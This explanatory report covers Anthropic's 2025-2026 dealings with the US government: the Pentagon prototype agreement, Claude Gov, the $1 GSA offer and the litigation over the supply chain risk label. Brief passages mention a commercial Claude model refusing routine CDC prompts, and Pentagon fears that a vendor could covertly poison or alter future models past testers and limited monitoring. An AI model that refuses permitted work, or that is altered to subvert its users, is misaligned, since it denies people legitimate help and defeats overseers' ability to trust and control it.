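# Anthropic's US government ties in 2025: the Pentagon agreement, the $1 offer and the advisory council

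## Anthropic's federal work and the Pentagon agreement of July 2025

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a large language model. Large language models learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Claude can answer questions, summarize documents, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 and released the first Claude in March 2023. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh safety and social effects as well as profit.

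On July 14, 2025, Anthropic announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, although the Pentagon initially committed about one percent of that amount. Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 on August 12, and on August 27 it formed an advisory council of former senators and security officials.

### The route into classified work

Anthropic entered defense and intelligence work through other companies. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Palantir built Claude into agencies' workflows on classified networks, and Amazon supplied infrastructure. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, listed the uses as processing complex data quickly, identifying trends, reviewing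 documents and helping officials with urgent decisions.

The standard Claude models were poorly suited to some of this work because they refused requests that are routine in an intelligence agency. Anthropic therefore built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon had access to them through the partners' platforms from March 2025, and Anthropic announced them publicly in June. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says that these models refuse less when handling classified information and better understand defense documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that matter to the agencies. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Anthropic said they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

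In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, authorized Claude at FedRAMP High, the strictest federal security approval for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified data. They also cleared it for the Pentagon's own Impact Levels 4 and 5. These approvals concern the security of the service that runs the model and don't guarantee that the model's answers are sound. Separately, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects.

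Anthropic's federal work also included civilian science. A week before the Pentagon award, the company announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence, would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff.

### What protects Claude from misuse, and what Claude Gov lacks

The fullest public account of Claude's safeguards in government use is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, issued that August, settled most of Anthropic's lawsuit in the company's favor. To reach that ruling, the judge first had to establish what Anthropic could control.

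Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which researchers call alignment. It also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Finally, its usage policy contractually bars customers from certain uses of Claude.

Claude Gov's models still come out of Anthropic's training, but they are less likely to refuse requests. Monitoring is much more limited. A tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block a request or change the model's behavior. In 2025, a commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows why a government customer might want a model that refuses less. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for a public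 health agency.

The usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser than the civilian one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting other people's computer systems). Throughout, it banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight.

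Accounts differ on who had accepted these bans. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions." The judge wrote, more narrowly, that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the policy. An officer who opened Claude inside a contractor's software may never have seen the terms.

The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit," and the way Anthropic delivers its models explains the phrase. Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it without Anthropic's supervision before they approve it for operations. After that, the model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts that soldiers and analysts enter. To provide a better version, Anthropic must train and supply a new model.

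Anthropic would therefore receive no automatic alert of a breach of either ban. It would have to learn of the breach from the customer, a contractor or a newspaper, and its remedies would presumably be those of any supplier with a complaint against a customer. The model might still refuse a request because of its training, but that tendency is not a way to enforce the contract.

Almost all of this rests on sworn declarations from Anthropic's side. The government did not rebut them, although it was well placed to, since the Pentagon runs the systems in question and had earlier suggested that Anthropic might have a back door into them. The lack of a rebuttal makes the technical account fairly strong evidence. It gives weaker support to Anthropic's statement that government customers had only ever given it positive feedback about Claude's performance, because a supplier is likely to remember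 praise.

### What the Pentagon ordered

The July agreement was Anthropic's first direct one with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the military's adoption of AI. It is a prototype other transaction agreement, a type distinct from standard federal contracts and grants. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes such agreements as a flexible but legally binding way to pay for research and prototypes without all the rules that apply to traditional contracts.

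The statute behind these agreements, 10 U.S.C. § 4022, favors companies that do not normally work for the military. It also allows the Pentagon to follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a second competition, as long as companies competed for the prototype. Possible later orders can therefore matter more to a vendor than the prototype itself.

Anthropic's agreement was for a "fixed amount", meaning the two sides set the price in advance and the government does not reimburse costs as they arise. Anthropic announced a two-year term, but the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives July 2026 as the expected completion date. (The Department of Defense adopted "Department of War" as a secondary name in September 2025, and its old notices now appear under that name.) Perhaps July 2026 was the target for the first prototypes and July 2027 the end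 of the term, though that is a guess.

Anthropic listed three kinds of work. It would identify with the Pentagon where AI could help most and build working prototypes from models fine-tuned, or trained further, on Pentagon data. It would work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI. The two sides would also exchange technical insights, performance data and feedback from operations.

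That was about all the public knew until September 2026, when a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes terms common to all four companies with such agreements (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI). The prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The contracts listed intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas where the companies would refine their models.

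The exchange of information was broader than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and join tabletop exercises (simulated crises that participants talk through). They would also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, which meant advising a customer on how much of their product to use.

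The companies also agreed to forecast risks from their own upcoming models. According to the contracts, the laboratories see new technology before anyone else and can help the Pentagon avoid a "strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far offered little evidence and favored risks that make the companies look good. She called the arrangement a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments. Her objection is sound for forecasts, because outsiders can hardly check a prediction about an unreleased model. It is weaker for existing models, at least Anthropic's, because the Pentagon and the cloud providers ran their own tests on each Claude model before using it.

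It is hard to tell how far Anthropic got. In its complaint, the company wrote that it had scoped out ways Claude could serve the Pentagon, and that officials had called Claude the best solution for some of the proposals. It described the prototype as something to design "eventually."

### "Agentic AI workflows"

CDAO (2025) said in its press release that the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas," but it did not define the phrase. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explained that a generative model can plan a vacation and pick the hotels, while an agentic one can also book the rooms on the traveler's credit card. An agentic workflow links such actions so that the software does a piece of staff work from start to finish, and a human sets the task or checks the result.

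Doug Matty, the head of CDAO, named a broad range of mission areas, including warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems. Breaking Defense noted that the military had already tried agents on staff work, and that it severely restricted but did not completely prohibit projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization. Ordinary errors are also riskier with agents, because a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may already have acted. The district court likewise noted that the risks of using Claude grow as human supervision decreases.

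CDAO presented the awards as part of a "commercial-first" approach, under which the Pentagon adapts products that companies already sell. CDAO was already giving staff access to several firms' models through an Army platform and through data systems such as Maven Smart System. The new agreements also brought in the companies' engineers.

### Four awards, and the money behind them

OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, in June 2025. All four awards had the same ceiling, and the companies' offers overlapped considerably. OpenAI described cyber defense and acquisition data analysis, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Google focused more on computing infrastructure, including its own AI chips and systems cut off from the internet for secret work, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support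 US Warfighters'*. xAI promised custom models for national security and engineers with government clearances.

| Company | Month of award | Recipient in the official notice | Ceiling | Obligated at award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Anthropic PBC | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | July 2025 | Google Public Sector LLC | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
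| xAI | July 2025 | AIQ Phase LLC (apparently xAI's contracting entity) | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |

The Pentagon's July 14 notice lists Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase but does not mention xAI. CDAO named xAI as the remaining winner the same day, so the award listed under AIQ Phase is almost certainly the one in the xAI row.

The four agreements' ceilings, the most the government can spend under each, add up to $800 million. Breaking Defense reported that total and warned that the Pentagon would reach it only by exercising every option on every agreement. At award, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company, meaning that it had legally committed the money but had not necessarily paid it. Those obligations total $7,999,992, about one percent of $800 million.

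The amount the Pentagon has actually paid Anthropic is not public. *HQ08832590014*, the agreement's entry on HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records, lists $2.0 million as both the total obligated and the full potential value of the award, so the $200 million appears only in the text of the Pentagon's announcement. The Pentagon last changed the entry on August 15, 2025, and anything it committed afterward would be missing.

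OpenAI's entry covers a later period and suggests what may have happened with Anthropic's agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that the obligation was still $2.0 million as of March 31, 2026. The Pentagon had extended the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar. Breaking Defense (2025) had contrasted the award's original one-year schedule with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which spread huge headline sums over many years, but nine months later the contrast looked weaker. Money for related work may have been paid under other contracts or recorded where the public cannot see it. Still, if Anthropic's agreement followed the same course, the company had earned at most about $2 million from it when the relationship broke down.

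That is a tiny sum for a company of this kind. Even the full $200 million would have been modest next to the $10 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI reported in June 2025. The agreement mostly offered Anthropic direct access to CDAO, Pentagon data to train on and a chance at larger orders.

The four agreements diverged as the Pentagon added new deliverables, whose descriptions it redacted from the released papers. One OpenAI document from early 2026 defined the company's national security models as having "minimal refusal rates." According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said that the text was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the phrase, and a Pentagon spokesperson said that no active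 contract with OpenAI contained it. Even if the text was only a draft, it indicates what the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic had already moved some way in that direction with Claude Gov, and a dispute over a demand to allow "all lawful uses" ended its own agreement.

### Reactions to the joint award

The Pentagon justified the awards by citing speed and access to talent. Matty said that commercial AI was already changing how the department supported its troops and kept its advantage over adversaries. Reformers in Congress had also long urged the Pentagon to look beyond its traditional contractors for better and cheaper technology.

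Most of the early criticism focused on xAI. A week before the announcement, its chatbot, Grok, had produced racist comments and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, also pointed out that Musk's company had received a government contract after he spent months cutting them through the Department of Government Efficiency. A Defense Department representative told her the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies.

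On September 10, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's contract with xAI. Her letter, summarized in her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), raised concerns about Grok's misinformation and antisemitic output, Musk's earlier access to sensitive government data, and how xAI had won the award. A former Pentagon contracting official had said that the award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI was to do, how the Pentagon would use Grok, and who would be accountable for its failures. She asked for answers by September 24.

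The suspicion about Musk's influence was reasonable, but the evidence for it was circumstantial. xAI received the same ceiling and first obligation as its three rivals, so the public figures show no favoritism in the terms. They do not explain why the Pentagon chose xAI, which was what Warren asked.

The Pentagon gave no public answer on the substance. *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*, published by DefenseScoop, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the department replies to members of Congress directly, and reports that xAI did not respond. DefenseScoop also reported that the Pentagon had recently shrunk its office for operational testing and that experts doubted whether CDAO still employed anyone who focused on responsible AI, a worry that applied to every company on the list. DefenseScoop overstated the lack of information when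 it wrote that no contracting records were online, since the Pentagon had published the July notice with the sums, but there was very little about what the companies would build.

Warren's staff confirmed that she had sent no letter about Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. In March 2026, after a further agreement between the Pentagon and xAI, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a second letter asking for a copy of that agreement and the safeguards against leaks of classified data. By then Hegseth had declared Anthropic, another company on the July list, a risk to national security.

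## The dispute over military use that ended the Pentagon agreement

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began talks on adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted looser terms for GenAI.mil than the usage policy its contractors had accepted. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and sign a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses."

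Such a clause changes who decides which uses are off limits. Under a usage policy, a customer must obey both the law and the vendor's list of banned uses. Under the clause, the Pentagon must obey only the law, which its own lawyers are usually the first to interpret. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The court did not list the restrictions Anthropic agreed to drop.

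### From bargaining to an ultimatum

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026, they emailed each other arguments and draft contract language. Judge Rita Lin later found the emails respectful throughout. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two bans.

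On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." It left less room for compromise with Anthropic because the demand now applied to all vendors, and an exception for one would have given the others reason to ask for the same.

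An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court file that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use. The government's file does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

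By then the two sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism," and on February 12 he gave The New York Times an interview on the same subject. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. The detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from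 other agencies. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Lin later found the two threats hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential. They conflict less than they seem to, because a buyer worries most about depending on a supplier when it distrusts that supplier. But if the Pentagon truly feared sabotage, it would gain little by forcing the company to keep supplying models.

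Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses of AI undermine democratic values or go beyond what the technology can reliably do.

### The orders of February 27 and the March designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier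 or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

The orders also applied to uses of Claude that had nothing to do with weapons or intelligence. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) said in its preliminary ruling of March 26 that the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and that a company could not be a defense contractor if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude. The court added that the government had never before applied the supply chain label to a domestic company.

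On Monday, March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 (March 6 in the appeals court's account), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors.

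OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for holding to its red lines and for not supporting Trump.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected officials and the officers under them decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier that can forbid a lawful use takes over part of that decision. As an example, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably see this as asking a company for permission.

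Michael's second argument was that nobody can fully inspect what a large language model has learned, so a vendor that disapproved of the Pentagon's work might alter a new version in ways that are hard to detect. He initially also wrote that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a battle. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a model after delivery, and it dropped that claim. Its lawyers then relied on the risk of a "poisoned" future version. Testing reduces that risk but cannot eliminate it, because testers cannot try every situation. The argument's weakness is that it applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference between Anthropic and other vendors was the government's distrust of Anthropic's leaders.

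The government also argued that ending its own contracts would not be enough, because Claude could remain inside products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. That is a practical reason for a wider exclusion, although Michael's memo did not mention it. Thayer (2026) made the broader case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces operational uncertainty when a mission-critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

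### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic defended its two bans on different grounds. Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by writing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This engineering judgment about current models came from the company's training and testing. He told Michael that the proposed limits reflected how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

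Anthropic justified the surveillance ban mostly by arguing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." Software can combine millions of records that reveal little individually to show where people go and whom they meet. A promise to obey the law offers limited protection if the law does not cover the practice. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported the ban in a brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion* (2026). Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

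The Pentagon's objection to a vendor veto is strongest against the surveillance ban. Manufacturers ordinarily warn buyers against unreliable uses, but one that forbids a use because it finds the law too permissive is substituting its own policy for that of Congress. Anthropic replied that nobody had to buy from it. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, but objects that Hegseth bypassed the ordinary procurement tools and used a law meant for hostile saboteurs against an American company.

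### When the July 2025 agreement ended

The public record gives no date on which the Pentagon cancelled the July 2025 agreement, and the available accounts conflict. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March 4 notice. But in the summer of 2026, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not suffered lasting harm, partly because its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin replied that this was only because her March order had restored the earlier state of affairs.

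The government's own statement is better evidence than a later summary, although it concerned federal contracts in general. The orders of February and March most likely ended the agreement in practice, since the Pentagon had little use for prototypes built on a model it was removing. The agreement may still be formally in force, since its two-year term runs to about July 2027. Neither court ordered the Pentagon to resume the work, and Lin's rulings expressly left the department free to end its contracts by lawful means and choose another supplier.

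### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth based his March determination on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On March 9, it sued over the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in Lin's court in California. It filed the second case the same day in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

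In early rulings, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called that decision "a resounding victory for military readiness," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts.

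The final rulings came on August 27 and September 25. Much of the difference between them comes from how each law defines a supply chain risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do to a system or product | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
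| Final ruling | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Lin held that § 3252 covers hidden acts such as hacking. She reasoned that Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth's letters to Congress also left out the discussion of less drastic measures that the law requires.

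The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers took a narrower position in court than Hegseth's post had. They said that under the § 3252 designation, contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a national security system under a general license. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

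Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes how they read the definition. In their reading, to "manipulate" is to skillfully arrange, operate or control, to "deny" is to decline to allow, and neither word requires a bad motive. The majority therefore thought that training Claude not to do certain things was enough to meet the definition, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

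The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it was concerned about later versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Lin had answered the same concern by pointing out that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. The majority also allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude separately.

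Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and concluded that it means intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the 2018 law therefore did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fit the definition.) She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

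The statute's text partly supports both sides. "Maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the rest. But the majority's definition has almost no limit when applied to AI, because every developer trains its models to decline some requests and so could be said to "manipulate" a product to "deny" a function. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the law's legislative history also points to a narrower purpose.

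### Free speech and the right to a hearing

The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. The two courts still conflict over free speech, where both judged the motives behind the same March determination.

Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth had written of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic took its case to the press. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. The government argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that signing the clause would not have spared the company.

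The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech but found that the advocacy did not cause the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential.

Timing alone does not show whether Amodei's refusal of the clause or his public criticism of it prompted the orders, because he did both in the same statement a day earlier. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he made the threat two days before that statement and tied it to the clause. The breadth of the orders supports Lin, because concern for military systems does not explain why a supplier should lose its defense work over a customer service chatbot. The challenge in her court covered Trump's order and the commercial ban, among other actions, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018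 law.

The courts also split on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before the Pentagon acted. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without notice. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's August 18 decision in favor of Hesai, which the government had labeled a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic afterward because it needed to act quickly. The majority added that any breach of the 2018 law's notice rules was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19 and responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3.

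### The state of play in December 2026

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that day that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

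The government appealed Lin's March order on April 2, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August ruling.

It is also uncertain whether the Pentagon still uses Claude. The 180-day deadline for removal passed at the start of September, but the March injunction had complicated the order. In late August Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use." She also cited spring news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Those reports appeared weeks after Hegseth declared the company a risk to the department's systems.

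## The $1 offer of Claude to federal agencies

Trump's order of February 2026 also covered civilian agencies, which had been able to get Claude for $1 since the previous August. GSA and Anthropic set up that offer in two steps, the first on August 5, 2025, when GSA added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of commercial products with pre-negotiated prices and terms. Sales through the schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in fiscal 2025. Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* hinted at the $1 offer by promising "unique pricing."

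The $1 price followed on August 12 through OneGov, GSA's program of government-wide deals made directly with technology companies. Agencies had traditionally bought software through resellers, which negotiated with each agency separately. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, argued in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that this wasted the government's buying power and left agencies with different terms for the same product.

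### What a dollar bought

Under the terms GSA announced, each participating agency could get two products for $1 for up to a year. Claude for Enterprise, the commercial version, connects to an organization's documents and to programs such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Claude for Government meets the FedRAMP High standard, so staff can use it with material such as law enforcement data. Claude Gov is a separate set of models for classified work, although the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used that name for what GSA had bought. Anthropic also promised technical support to help agencies use Claude in their work.

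Executive agencies could order from the schedule. The offer also covered Congress and the courts, but they had to approve it themselves and buy through their own contracts.

The $1 offer was narrower than its announcement suggested. GSA had promised Anthropic's "frontier models," but Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a reseller's purchase guide, limits buyers to Haiku and Sonnet, excluding the larger Opus models. It also limits the executive branch offer to civilian agencies, so the Pentagon could not use it. Buyers could get the $1 deal only through Carahsoft, even though the program was meant to deal directly with manufacturers.

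Sources disagree about whether the $1 price was per agency or per user. GSA wrote "per agency" and Carahsoft wrote "per organization," but two news reports, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) and *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026), call it a price per user. An agency of 10,000 people would owe $1 under the first reading and $10,000 under the second. The GSA and Carahsoft documents are the better evidence because they come from the buyer and the seller.

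GSA's figures give a rough idea of what the same agency might otherwise have paid. In September 2026, GSA said its AI deals with all vendors had saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million employees access to AI tools. That is about $400 per employee, or $4 million for an agency of 10,000. GSA did not explain its method, and the real saving was probably smaller, since an agency that would have bought only 500 licenses at the normal price saved nothing on the other 9,500.

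### The rival offers

OpenAI had made a $1 offer on August 6. According to CDO Magazine's *After OpenAI, GSA Strikes $1 Government-Wide AI Deal with Anthropic* (2025), OpenAI's offer covered the executive branch workforce, so Anthropic's main addition was Congress and the courts. Feiner, a policy reporter at The Verge, thought Anthropic was trying to outdo OpenAI. Google then offered a lower price than either company.

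| Company | Announced | Price per agency | Product | What became of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 6, 2025 | $1 | ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% discount on usage from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | August 12, 2025 | $1 | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | 40% discount on usage, announced October 27, 2026 |
| Google | August 21, 2025 | $0.47 | Gemini for Government | Still on offer in late October 2026, with a November 15 expiry |

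GSA announced the OpenAI terms (GSA, 2025) and the Google terms (GSA, 2025). The companies were competing for users, who might still want the product at a commercial price, since the difference between $1 and 47 cents is too small to affect any agency's budget.

### Arguments over the price

Officials first defended the offer as a way to spread AI quickly. Michael Rigas, GSA's acting administrator, said it put the most advanced American models "directly into the hands of those serving the American people." Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public sector business, said agencies should not have to choose between capability and affordability.

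Stanton later gave the more practical reason that agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a lengthy purchase. Federal buying is slow, and requirements are hard to write for a tool nobody in the office has used. Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official quoted in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), said the deals had been "tremendous in order to really prove value." At the same event, Birgit Smeltzer, director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said some agencies had used the OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts.

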